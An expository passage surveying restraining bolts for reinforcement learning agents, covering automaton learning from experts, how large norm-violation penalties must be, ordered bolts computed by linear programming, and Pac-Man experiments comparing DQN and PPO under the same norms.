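In Breakout, one agent has to hit the bricks by steering the ball, while the other can also shoot straight up at them. Both learned to follow the rule, which is the main evidence for the claim that one bolt fits different agents. However, their walls had different sizes, and the bolt has a label for every brick, so the agents shared a rule written out for two slightly different walls. The difference in training time comes from the walls as well as from the agents.

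Sapientino is an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5×7 grid and beeps to mark each visit. Each of the seven colours has three cells. The robot knows its position and orientation but cannot sense colours, so it has to learn where to beep from the bolt's rewards and automaton states. If someone rearranged the colours, the rule would stay the same, but the learned policy would make the robot beep in the wrong cells.

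The Sapientino experiments have two robots and two rules, but the paper shows curves for only two of the four combinations, and these differ in both robot and rule. It reports similar results for other configurations, but the published curves alone don't show the same Sapientino bolt working on both robots.

The Minecraft-like grid provides a cleaner comparison. The agent has to collect resources and use tools in a given order, and both kinds of robot learned all ten tasks. De Giacomo and colleagues kept Sapientino's state representation and learning method but replaced the labels, the automata and some of the actions. For example, "get" and "use" replaced "beep". The 2019 paper mentions this experiment but doesn't show the results, which appeared in the 2020 summary.

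In all these cases, a new agent or a new bolt meant a new round of training. The software stayed the same and, for the new bolts, so did the agent's senses. The trained policy didn't carry over, and could hardly have done so, because a 3 from the bolt may mean "three columns cleared" under one rule and "wood collected" under another.

The graphs plot the average reward during training and a score for the best policy so far, with random exploration switched off. In Breakout the score is the number of columns the paddle cleared in the right order, and at the party it is the number of correct deliveries. Neither measure shows how many violations occurred during training or how much task reward the agent lost because of the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues also set each time limit so that training would always find a policy satisfying the rule, so the runs can show that the method can work but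 not how often it fails.

### Learning the automaton from an expert

A restraining bolt can be built from demonstrations when nobody has written the rule down. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, used this approach to transfer behaviour from an expert to a learner with different senses and actions. The bolt's sensors turn each of the expert's runs into a sequence of labels, and the expert marks each run as good or bad. An algorithm then builds an automaton that accepts the good runs and rejects the bad ones, and the learner's bolt uses this automaton.

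The algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It normally relies on a teacher who knows the correct automaton and answers two kinds of question. A membership question is whether a particular sequence is good. Once L* has enough answers to construct a candidate automaton, it poses an equivalence question, which is whether the candidate is correct. If it is not, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence that the candidate misclassifies, and L* continues from there. With such a teacher, L* always finds the correct automaton, in time polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the longest counterexample.

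Here the expert doesn't know the automaton, so a program has to act as the teacher, using the recorded runs. It answers a membership question with "no" if the sequence is among the bad runs and "yes" otherwise. It approves a candidate automaton that accepts all the good runs and none of the bad ones. L* tends to try small automata first, and De Giacomo and colleagues expect these to generalise better.

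Treating unrecorded sequences as acceptable makes the method rely mostly on the bad runs. This matters little if the rule is a task with many recorded failures. It could be serious for a prohibition, because a careful expert rarely violates the rule, so the record would contain few violations to learn from. The paper stresses that the method needs enough good and bad examples.

The tests used an easy and a hard version of the same three games:

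| Game | Expert | Learner | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Paddle that fires, with no ball; perceives only its own position | Paddle that must use the ball; also perceives the ball's position and speed | Clear columns from left to right |
| Sapientino | Moves in four directions | Has to turn and drive | Visit red, green and blue in order, without a wrong beep |
| Minecraft-like grid | Jumps straight to any resource or tool | Has to turn and drive | Get iron, get wood, use the factory |

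WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, the web page for these experiments, gives examples of the recorded runs. In Sapientino the only good sequence was red, green, blue. The bad ones included visiting nothing, visiting only blue, and visiting red and then green twice. Before learning, the program removed all steps at which no label was true, so a slow run and a fast run looked the same. This helps when an expert teleports and a learner has to drive, but it would also remove the timing that a rule with a deadline depends on.

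To check the learner against the original rule, the researchers then ran its final policy alongside the automaton of the original formula, rather than the one L* had built, and observed whether this automaton reached a final state. The learned automata usually differed from the originals, but according to the paper they were consistent with the target tasks, and the learner succeeded in all three games. The paper gives no learning curves because the researchers considered the results similar to those from 2019.

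Using the original formula for the check was a good idea, because a flaw in the learned automaton could otherwise go unnoticed. But the same formula had also sorted the expert's runs into good and bad, so the study didn't test whether an expert who can't state a rule would sort them correctly. WhiteMech describes both versions of Breakout as deterministic, so a fixed policy from a fixed start always produces the same run. A successful check there tests only one path through the automaton.

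The learner and the expert differed mostly in how they moved. In Sapientino both could beep, and in the Minecraft-like grid both could "get" and "use", the actions that the labels depended on. In Breakout, one paddle shot the bricks and the other hit them with a ball, but the rule concerned only the state of the wall. The experiments therefore don't test a norm that refers to an action the new agent doesn't have.

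### Other learning algorithms, and prohibitions

All the agents so far learned in much the same way. Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, gave the same rules to three deep learning algorithms: PPO, A2C and DQN. The agents saw a 6×6 grid as an image and had to reach a green square. The researchers gave the network one input for each automaton state and switched on the input for the current one, rather than using a single integer, because the numbering of the states is arbitrary. They mainly studied unreliable labels, but their results also bear on whether a rule can move between learners.

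PPO, DQN and A2C all learned to stay on the edge of the grid, but their average rewards were about 79, 74 and 64 respectively, when the maximum under the rule was 92 to 94. A2C and DQN also learned to avoid the top right corner, and both came within about three points of the maximum. In Breakout, DQN did not follow the rule and ended with a reward of −240 after 2.8 million frames, but it had never learned to play the game. Verma and colleagues judged compliance by inspecting the behaviour themselves.

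Avoiding the corner is a plain prohibition, which is unusual in this research. Most of the formulas for the original bolt describe something to accomplish, and the 2018 preprint called them goals. Prohibitions appear mainly as conditions on a task, such as serving everyone without giving alcohol to minors. The 2020 summary includes a separate bolt against using "get" or "use" in the wrong place, but the published score counts completed tasks, not violations. Neufeld and colleagues later reversed the scheme and penalized violations, so evidence about the original bolt doesn't automatically apply to theirs.

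The rules in these experiments also reduce the agents' returns very little. A paddle in Breakout earns the same reward for each brick in any order, so clearing the columns from left to right only takes some extra time. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the 2019 experiments, a reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps about 90% of its value. By contrast, a ban on cutting trees takes away about 68 of the 143 points the merchant could otherwise expect.

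## How large the penalty for a violation must be

A ban on cutting trees costs the merchant money, so whether it works depends on how many points the bolt gives for obeying it or deducts for breaking it. Neufeld and colleagues showed in 2024 that there may be no right size of reward for a conditional norm, so their normative restraining bolt (NRB) penalizes violations instead. The penalty for a single norm only has to be large enough, but how large depends on prices, distances and the agent's discount factor, which the automaton doesn't contain.

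### Why rewarding compliance fails

The original bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues rewards compliance, and a conditional norm counts as satisfied even when nothing has triggered it. With the formula □(at tree → ¬extract) for the ban on cutting trees, the bolt therefore rewards the merchant for every step that isn't a violation, even far from any tree. The agent can then collect more reward by prolonging the run, and in the experiments of Neufeld and colleagues it got stuck in cycles.

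Their worked example is the small map with one rock and one tree, where extracting a resource brings 50 points and selling it 100. The merchant again starts in the dangerous cell, but now a bolt pays it r points per compliant step. The example compares three policies:

| Policy | Task reward | Reward from the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: take only the ore and sell it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
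| Disobey: take ore and wood and sell both | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Loiter: stay in the dangerous cell | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

The loitering merchant keeps trying to escape from the bandits. After 15 failed attempts it reaches the maximum damage and loses 50 points. But because it has not touched a tree, the bolt has rewarded it for 15 steps, while an obedient merchant that finishes its work is rewarded for only ten.

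Obeying is better than disobeying if the lost reward rγ⁴ is larger than the profit from the wood, 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

which is 103.14 when γ is 0.9. Obeying is better than loitering if the bolt's five extra payments are worth less than the task:

r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

This requires r to be below 59.99. No number is both above 103.14 and below 59.99, so the merchant either cuts the tree or loiters. A different discount factor γ could help. At 0.8, the bounds are 76.2 and 123.3, so any r between them meets both requirements. However, Neufeld and colleagues point out that someone may already have tuned γ to the agent's main task.

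The example leaves out a fourth policy: waste one step on a hopeless escape attempt, then do the job. If V is the value of obeying at once, this policy is worth r + 0.9V, which exceeds V when r is above about 21.6. The merchant therefore starts to delay at a much smaller reward than 59.99, though it may still finish its work afterwards.

The lower bound is debatable too. On the usual reading of "always", one cut makes the formula false for the rest of the run, so the merchant would lose the bolt's reward at that step and every later one. In that case r would only have to exceed about 22.0. That is still slightly more than 21.6, so there is still no reward that makes the merchant both obey and do its work.

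### Fining the violation

The NRB uses the opposite formula, ◇(at tree ∧ extract), and subtracts r points when it comes true. The right-hand column of the table above then contains only one entry, −rγ⁴ for the disobedient merchant. Obeying is worth 75.4 points and loitering −10.3, regardless of the fine. The fine therefore has no upper bound, but its lower bound is still 103.14 because it has to outweigh the same profit.

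The label Done would also stop the loitering. It lets a formula give its reward only at the end of the episode, so the merchant gains nothing by delay. If the bolt gives the reward at step ten, when the merchant sells its goods, the reward must exceed 50/γ⁶ + 100, or about 194. The argument against rewarding compliance therefore applies only to rewards given at every step.

The fine still has two advantages over a single payment at the end. After a first violation, the merchant has already lost the final payment and has no reason to spare the next tree, whereas the NRB's automaton resets and the bolt fines each cut. The merchant also pays the fine at the same moment as it profits from cutting, while the value of the final payment shrinks with the distance to the market. If the market were 20 steps from the tree, the final payment would have to be about 511 points, compared with about 62 for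 the fine.

A fine can still be too high when the task requires a violation. If the only road to the market crosses a dangerous cell and the fine for entering it exceeds all the merchant can earn on the other side, the best policy is to stay at home. Neufeld and colleagues later found with neural networks that, when there are several norms, a high fine for violating one can increase violations of another.

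In the 2024 experiments, the pacifist merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload when attacked, and the penalty for cutting wood was 100. Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error, as they did the 50-point penalty for reaching the market late.

### The same fine at other prices and on other maps

The inequality makes it possible to work out what happens when someone copies the ban to a different setting. Let n be the number of steps from the tree to the market. The fine must then satisfy

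r > 50 + 100γⁿ

The distance from the starting cell to the tree doesn't matter, because γ discounts the fine and the profit equally over that stretch. On the original map n is 6. Suppose a designer has chosen a fine of 110:

| Change | Fine must exceed | Does 110 work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103.14 | Yes |
| All prices double | 206.29 | No |
| The market is 2 steps from the tree | 131.00 | No |
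| The market is 10 steps from the tree | 84.87 | Yes |
| The agent's discount factor is 0.99 | 144.15 | No |

Neufeld and colleagues published only the first threshold. The others were calculated by putting new numbers into their inequality, not measured in experiments. These calculations assume a tree on the merchant's route, one norm, and an agent that has trained in the new setting and found its best policy.

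In the three rows where a penalty of 110 fails, the formula, the automaton and the labels are unchanged and still work. The automaton registers the violation and the bolt subtracts the points, but the merchant cuts the tree anyway because the wood brings in more points than the penalty takes away. The problem would show up in a log of violations but not in a check of the automaton.

The failures also appear only after retraining. If prices double and the merchant keeps following its old policy, it continues to spare the tree, since a fixed policy doesn't respond to prices. Someone who tests the bolt before retraining would conclude that it still works.

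Since γⁿ lies between 0 and 1, the threshold is always between 50 and 150 with these rewards. A penalty of 151 is therefore large enough on every map of this kind, at every distance and with every discount factor below 1. A designer who knows the rewards but not the map can choose a large enough penalty in advance. No such limit exists if the rewards are unknown.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

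Ranking norms by importance is easier than choosing exact penalties, such as 15 points for violating one norm and 57 for violating another. The ordered normative restraining bolt (ONRB), which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore takes a ranking as input, and an algorithm computes the penalties.

The method first separates the norms from the task. Where the NRB has one reward per step, the ONRB has a list: for each norm, −1 if this step violates it and 0 if not, and then the task reward. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each entry. For norm i, the value of a policy is minus Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the expected number of violations, with later ones discounted. Given penalties r₁ and r₂, the agent chooses its actions to maximise

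V(task) − r₁C₁ − r₂C₂

This is the same total as under the NRB, but the penalties are now outside the learned estimates, so a designer can change them without erasing what the agent has learned about each norm.

The ranking is lexicographic. It first selects the policies with the smallest C₁, then, among these, the ones with the smallest C₂, and so on down the list. The task comes last, so it only decides between policies that are equally good for every norm. Neufeld and colleagues call the result a prioritised compliance policy and prove that one always exists.

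The remaining problem is to find penalties that make this policy the best one for an agent that simply adds everything up. A linear program does this. It looks for the smallest possible sum of penalties such that the target policy scores higher than every competitor by at least a small margin ε. In the wood example, the target policy has a task value of 75.37 and no violations. Its competitor has a task value of 143.04 and one violation at step four, which counts as 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. The program has to satisfy

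75.37 ≥ 143.04 − 0.6561r + ε

The smallest penalty that solves the problem is just above 67.67/0.6561 = 103.14, the same threshold as before. This threshold is the agent's gain from breaking the norm divided by the discounted number of violations.

Writing down these inequalities requires knowing the competing policies. There are far too many policies to list, but only those that are best for some choice of penalties matter. This set is called the convex hull, and an algorithm called convex hull value iteration (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) computes it. Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state and repeatedly updates it from the reward and the values of the next states. The convex hull version stores a set of value lists per state. In each update, it discounts the lists for the next states, adds the reward, combines the sets for all the next states an action can lead to, and merges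 the sets for the different actions. It then drops every list that no choice of penalties would make the best.

The merchant can learn without a model of its world, but value iteration, the algorithm that computes its penalties, in its standard form needs a model that gives the transition probabilities. This matters when moving norms to a new environment, where a model is likely to be missing.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) discusses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which enforces a ranking by ordering the objectives directly instead of using penalties. The agent therefore has no penalties that could go out of date, although its estimates still come from one environment.

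### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues prove that when norms don't conflict, some policy minimises the discounted number of violations of every norm at once. Here, norms don't conflict if every state has at least one action that is optimal for all of them together. They also prove that when norms do conflict, any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

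Both results are about optimal policies, so they do not cover an agent that is still exploring or has stopped learning too early. Both also discount violations, so later ones count for less. With γ at 0.9, one violation now counts as 1, while two violations at steps ten and eleven count as 0.35 + 0.31 = 0.66. By this measure, the two later violations are better than the one now. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, also discount violations, but concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

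An expected number is also an average over runs. Leaving discounting aside, one violation in each of ten runs gives the same average as ten violations in one run and none in the other nine, though people may care a great deal about the difference. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) makes the general point that a weighted sum cannot separate goals for each episode from goals for the average, and that fixed weights can find only policies on the convex hull. This limit doesn't affect a strict ranking, because its best policy is always on the hull, but there may be no penalties that produce the compromise a designer wants between two norms.

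### Why the more important norm can have the smaller penalty

The 2025 paper has three case studies on the merchant's map. In the first, the merchant must reach the market before sundown and, with lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. These norms conflict because the merchant cannot reach the market without crossing one dangerous area. The algorithm computed a penalty of 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second, and reached the market in time, although the more dangerous route had more resources.

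A penalty only has to offset what the agent would gain from a violation. The merchant gains little by being late, because it earns its money at the market. The prospect of a sale already gives it a reason to cross the dangerous area, so the 15.5-point penalty probably only has to add the remaining incentive. The second dangerous area offers extra resources, so keeping the merchant out of it takes a larger penalty.

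The two penalties therefore rank the norms correctly only in combination with this task reward. Suppose someone copies the penalties to a merchant that gets no reward at the market. It can cross the dangerous area and lose 57.5 points, or wait in a safe cell near home and lose 15.5 when the sun goes down. It will wait, breaking the more important norm to keep the less important one. Raising both penalties by the same factor would not help, and with a large enough factor even the original merchant would stay at home.

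In the second case study, which has the pacifist norms and forced movement toward the market, the computed penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for not unloading when attacked, compared with 5 and 120 in the hand-tuned version. The ranking made no difference because a merchant under attack can always unload, so it never has to choose between the norms.

The penalty needed to make the agent avoid danger was 57.5 points in one case study and 2.9 in the other, although the formula was the same. The forced movement may explain part of the difference. The second norm is another likely reason. A merchant that has to give up its goods whenever bandits attack can expect little profit from a dangerous area, so a small extra penalty is enough to keep it away. If so, a penalty of 2.9 is enough only when combined with the duty to unload, and a merchant given just the ban on danger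 and that penalty would fight its way through.

In the third case study, the ban on cutting wood had a penalty of 88.1, and the permission to cut when carrying no wood cancelled it from step 15 on. The merchant passed the first tree without cutting it, cut the second one after the permission started, and left the other trees alone.

These penalties are minimal by design, which is a drawback for reuse. A minimal penalty is right at the threshold, so even a small increase in the gain from a violation makes it too low. In the wood example, moving the market one step closer to the tree raises the threshold from 103.14 to 109.05. Other penalties can produce the same behaviour. When Neufeld and colleagues later searched for penalties on the merchant's map by trying many values, they found different numbers but the same policy. It makes sense to add a margin to the penalty before moving a single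 norm, but when norms conflict, a margin on one penalty can upset its balance with the other.

### What a change requires

Since each norm has its own Q-function, a designer can switch a norm off while the agent is running. When the agent compares actions, it multiplies that norm's estimates by 0 while the norm is off and by the usual penalty once it is back in force. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the linear program may have to run again with the suspended norm's penalty set to 0, but the hull stays valid. With the pacifist norms, for example, a penalty of 2.9 points may no longer keep the merchant out of danger once the duty to unload is suspended.

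The stored estimates, however, only predict what will happen if the agent takes one action and then returns to the policy it learned with the norms in force. Suppose the ban on wood is suspended and a tree stands two cells off the merchant's road. Under the learned policy, the merchant would not cut the tree on arrival, so the estimate for stepping toward it counts the detour as wasted time. The merchant would cut a tree it passes, but it might not go looking for one. The paper's theorems apply to a fixed set of penalties and don't establish how good the policy is after a suspension.

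For other changes, more of the work has to be done again. The first row below follows the paper, and the rest follow from how the method works:

| Change | Convex hull | Penalties | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend or restore a norm the agent has learned | Keep | Perhaps solve again | None |
| Change the ranking | Keep | Solve again | Again |
| Multiply all task rewards by the same factor | Rescale | Multiply by that factor | None |
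| Change a single price | Compute again | Solve again | Again |
| Change the map or its dynamics | Compute again | Solve again | Again |
| Add a new norm | Compute again | Solve again | Again |

If all prices double and the designer also doubles the penalties, every policy's total doubles, so the best policy stays the best. This is the only change to the task reward that needs no new training. If only the price of wood rises, some policies gain more than others, and the old hull no longer gives their values.

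To save time, the implementation compares the policies only from the merchant's starting cell, so the penalties come with no guarantee for a merchant that starts elsewhere.

Computing the hull can take a lot of time and memory. In the worst case, the hull contains as many policies as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With five actions and only ten states, that is almost ten million, and every automaton multiplies the number of states. For the two norms in the first case study, the computation took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The other two case studies ran on a computer with 16 GB. Neufeld and colleagues describe the computation as very demanding but note that it is done only once, before training. A norm that has to work on many maps requires a separate computation for each map.

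### Weights for moral values

The idea of computing minimal weights comes from a group that works on moral values. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2021) introduces an algorithm that automates the design of environments in which an agent learns to behave ethically. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) first turns a moral value into a reward function. It then combines this function with the task reward so that the agent puts the ethical objective first, a step called "ethical embedding".

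In their example, a game about civility, an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can quickly throw the garbage aside, at the risk of hitting another agent, or take longer to carry it to a bin. The weight on the ethical reward must be large enough to make up for the delay. As *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains, the method chooses the smallest weight that still guarantees ethical behaviour, to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

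Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that morality includes actions that are good but not obligatory, such as charity, so their agent should also act in the most praiseworthy way. A bolt that only punishes violations cannot encourage such actions. However, their approach requires people to write the ethical reward function by hand, which Neufeld and colleagues consider a source of error that logical formulas help to avoid.

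*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several ranked values. The paper's autonomous vehicle has to balance safety, comfort and "achievement", which stands for the vehicle's own objective, and it drives differently depending on how the values are ranked. Tulcan adds a version of the ordered bolt that treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation whenever those values justify it.

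### Weighing norms only against each other

Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the task reward out of the calculation, so penalties don't have to be weighed against it. Their simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and don't let humans come to harm (40,000). At every step, the robot can suspend any norm and take a penalty equal to its weight. The robot chooses which norms to suspend, whereas in the ONRB the designer does. An algorithm uses a complete model of the environment to compute the behaviour with the lowest expected discounted total of penalties.

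In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot takes three steps to evaporate. Suspending the cleaning norm for those steps carries a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97, with a discount factor of 0.99. The penalty for vacuuming the puddle would be 200, so the robot waits. In another scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and a person in the next room enters with a probability of 0.125 per step. The expected penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

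The weights would stay valid if the robot's task reward were doubled, because a task reward would only be used to choose among actions that are equally good under the norms. In exchange for this independence, the method needs the full transition probabilities, and its time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of norms.

The weights still interact with the discount factor. In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass. The warning would probably interrupt a phone call, so its expected penalty is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming up the glass, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass. With a discount factor of 0.995, the total would be 203.98, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead.

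## One set of norms, several deep learning agents: the Pac-Man experiments

Unlike the merchant's world, most applications are too large for a Q-table, so in 2026 Neufeld and colleagues attached the normative restraining bolt to agents that learn with neural networks and tested them on the arcade game Pac-Man. They gave the same bolts, with the same penalties, to two learning algorithms, so their results also show what happens to a norm when the agent changes but the environment and the task reward stay the same.

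### The game and its norms

Pac-Man moves through a maze of 5 by 18 cells, where it can go in four directions or stop. The maze contains 55 food pellets worth 10 points each. Pac-Man loses a point with every step, and eating all the food wins the game and earns another 500 points. A blue ghost and an orange ghost move at random, and if either catches Pac-Man, the game ends with a loss of 500 points. Eating one of the two power pellets lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each.

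The highest possible score is 1,795: 550 for the food, 500 for winning and 800 for eating both ghosts twice, minus at least 55 points for steps taken. A ban on eating ghosts lowers the maximum to 995.

Neufeld and colleagues combined four norms into six norm bases. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and a permission makes an exception for the blue ghost. The "hungry" norm is an achievement obligation to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. The "penalty" norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation that requires Pac-Man to stop for a turn after eating a ghost.

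| Norm base | Norms | What Pac-Man should do |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Ban on eating ghosts | Eat no ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Ban, permission for blue | Never eat the orange ghost |
| Hungry | Duty to eat a ghost before 100 points | Eat a ghost early |
| HungryVegan | Duty, ban | Eat one ghost early and no more |
| HungryVegetarian | Duty, ban, permission for blue | Eat the blue ghost early, never the orange one |
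| HungryPenaltyVegan | Duty, ban, duty to stop after eating | Eat one ghost early, then stop for a turn |

In HungryVegan, Pac-Man cannot keep both norms, and the duty to eat has priority over the ban. The violation specification for the duty is

◇(score 0 ∧ (¬eat ghost U score 100))

Eating a ghost brings 200 points, which lifts the score past 100 at the same moment. Under this formula, it is a violation if both events are labelled in the same step, so the labelling function has to output the label for eating the ghost at least one step before the label for the score.

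### Automaton states as inputs to a network

In the main experiments, the network receives 83 numbers that describe the game, such as the score and the locations of the ghosts and the nearest food. It also receives one input for each automaton state, as in the experiments of Verma and colleagues. Three automata with three states each therefore add only nine inputs, whereas they could multiply the number of rows in a Q-table by 27.

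In a second version, the agent receives images of the screen. The researchers convert each image to greyscale, shrink it to a third of its height and width, and stack two consecutive frames so that the network can detect motion. Three convolutional layers, which respond to local visual patterns, turn the images into a list of features. The researchers add the automaton states to this list, and two further layers process the combined list.

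One of the two learning algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), replaces the Q-table with a network that estimates the value of each action. It learns much as Q-learning does, but it stores recent steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too similar. The other, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a network that directly outputs a probability for each action. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how far a single update can go. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a probability of 0.3 above 0.36 does not improve the training objective any further.

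Neufeld and colleagues dropped the ordered bolt's separate estimate for each norm because standard software for deep reinforcement learning doesn't support it. The penalties and the task reward again form a single number, so a designer can no longer suspend a norm in a trained agent by setting its weight to zero.

### The car that never leaves the garage

The ordered bolt computes its penalties from a strict ranking of norms, which would be infeasible for Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues also object to the ranking itself. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Driving always carries some risk of a collision, however small, while staying in the garage carries none. Under a strict ranking, neither the benefit to the passenger nor any other norm can outweigh that difference, so the car stays in the garage.

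Their alternative is to let people define a score for whole policies and then search for penalties that produce a policy with a high score. In the experiments, the score is

ζ = average return ÷ highest possible reward + the sum over all norms i of b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ most possible violations)

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms can share a rank. The base b determines how much more each rank counts than the one below it. If b is large enough, the highest-scoring policy is the one a strict ranking would select. With a smaller b, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one.

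In HungryVegetarian, the duty to eat has rank 2 and the ban has rank 1. Pac-Man can break the duty at most once per game and eat the orange ghost at most twice. With b at 10, one violation of the duty per game lowers the score by 100, and one orange ghost eaten per game lowers it by 5. An extra 0.01 violations of the duty per game are therefore acceptable if they save more than 0.2 orange ghosts. With b at 100, they would have to save more than two, which is impossible.

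The same arithmetic shows that b must be chosen as carefully as a penalty, because a value that suits Pac-Man could be disastrous in traffic. Suppose a car has a single norm of rank 1 and earns the highest possible reward for completing a trip. Staying in the garage then scores b, and driving with a collision probability of p scores 1 + b(1 − p). With b at 10, driving scores higher whenever p is below 0.1, so the car would accept almost one collision in ten trips.

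To see how much b matters in the game, Neufeld and colleagues used other values of b to rescore the sets of penalties they had tried for HungryVegetarian. As b increased, the best set led to slightly fewer violations of the duty to eat, but the agent ate many more orange ghosts. This also raised the game score, since each orange ghost is worth 200 points. They conclude that relaxing the strict ranking gives better results overall. However, they had searched for penalties with b set to 10, and a new search with another value might have found better ones.

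### Searching for penalties

The agent learns only from the task reward and the penalties, and the researchers use ζ to compare the resulting policies. For each norm base, the search tried 100 sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. It used the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which uses the locations of the better and worse earlier attempts to propose new ones near the better ones. For every set, the researchers trained five policies and ran each for 1,000 games.

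Before the search, they used hand-picked penalties to find out how much training each norm base needs and which algorithm performs better on it. DQN was slightly better on Vegan, where 2.5 million steps were enough. PPO was clearly better on HungryVegan and HungryPenaltyVegan, which took 20 million steps. The search then used only the better algorithm for each base. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so training 500 takes about 2,500 hours. The search doesn't need the huge amount of memory that the ordered bolt's computation does, but repeating it for every new agent or maze would take a lot of computing time.

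For Vegan, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth. As the penalty increased, both the violations and the score fell until they levelled off, so a wide range of penalties works about equally well. For HungryVegan, a higher penalty for breaking either norm generally reduced violations of that norm, but too high a penalty for eating ghosts also made Pac-Man neglect its duty to eat one.

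### The same penalties with another learner

Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new policies per norm base with each algorithm and ran every policy for 10,000 games. They did not reuse the best results from the search, because those would have been partly due to luck. In the table, the first number in each pair is for DQN and the second for PPO. Violations are averages per game.

| Norm base | Penalties tuned with | Violations of the duty to eat | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won |
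|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | – | 0.647 / 0.727 | 3.712 / 3.644 | 84% / 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 / 0.005 | 93% / 89% |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 / 0.024 | 90% / 88% |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.121 / 0.056 | – | 82% / 83% |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 0.406 / 0.036 | 0.093 / 1.032 | 18% / 82% |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 0.173 / 0.048 | 0.206 / 0.400 | 89% / 86% |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 0.119 / 0.033 | 0.860 / 1.099 | 77% / 90% |

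(In the first row, every ghost counts as forbidden.)

The choice of learning algorithm hardly matters for the plain ban on eating ghosts. The penalty search used DQN, and PPO complied slightly better with the same penalty. The bolt deducts the penalty as soon as Pac-Man eats a ghost, and almost any large penalty is enough.

The results for HungryVegan were very different. With PPO, Pac-Man behaved as intended, eating about one ghost per game and winning 82% of its games. With DQN and the same penalties, it broke the more important norm in 41% of games and won only 18%.

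DQN's low number of forbidden ghosts eaten is misleading, because Pac-Man is supposed to eat a ghost here and did so in at most 9% of games. In about half of all games, it neither ate a ghost nor violated the duty to eat one. This is possible only if its score never reached 100, the deadline for eating a ghost, either because a ghost caught it early or because it left the food alone. The automaton therefore registered no violation, and Pac-Man avoided both penalties because it played poorly.

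It is less clear whether the penalties or the algorithm caused the failure. DQN had already done poorly on this norm base with the hand-picked penalties, which suggests that the algorithm is at least partly responsible. But with HungryPenaltyVegan, which contains the same conflict and one more norm, DQN won 77% of its games and broke the duty to eat in only 12%. The search had also tuned those penalties with PPO, but separately, so they may have suited DQN better. Only a search with DQN on HungryVegan could settle this, and Neufeld and colleagues did not run one.

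The results for HungryVegetarian also show that the search for penalties is imprecise. The researchers tested a second set of penalties for this norm base. With DQN, the second set reduced violations of the duty to eat from 0.173 to 0.078 and the figure for orange ghosts from 0.206 to 0.052, while the game score fell by about 40 points. It was therefore better by the researchers' own measure, although the search had selected the first set. With only five policies per attempt, a good set of penalties can easily look worse than it is.

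### An unused permission

Under Vegetarian, Pac-Man ate the blue ghost 1.90 times per game with DQN but only 0.73 times with PPO. Without norms, it ate the blue ghost more than 1.8 times per game with either algorithm. Eating fewer blue ghosts broke no norm, and Pac-Man also ate fewer orange ghosts with PPO than with DQN. But it scored 963 with PPO and 1,214 with DQN, and almost all of the difference came from eating fewer blue ghosts.

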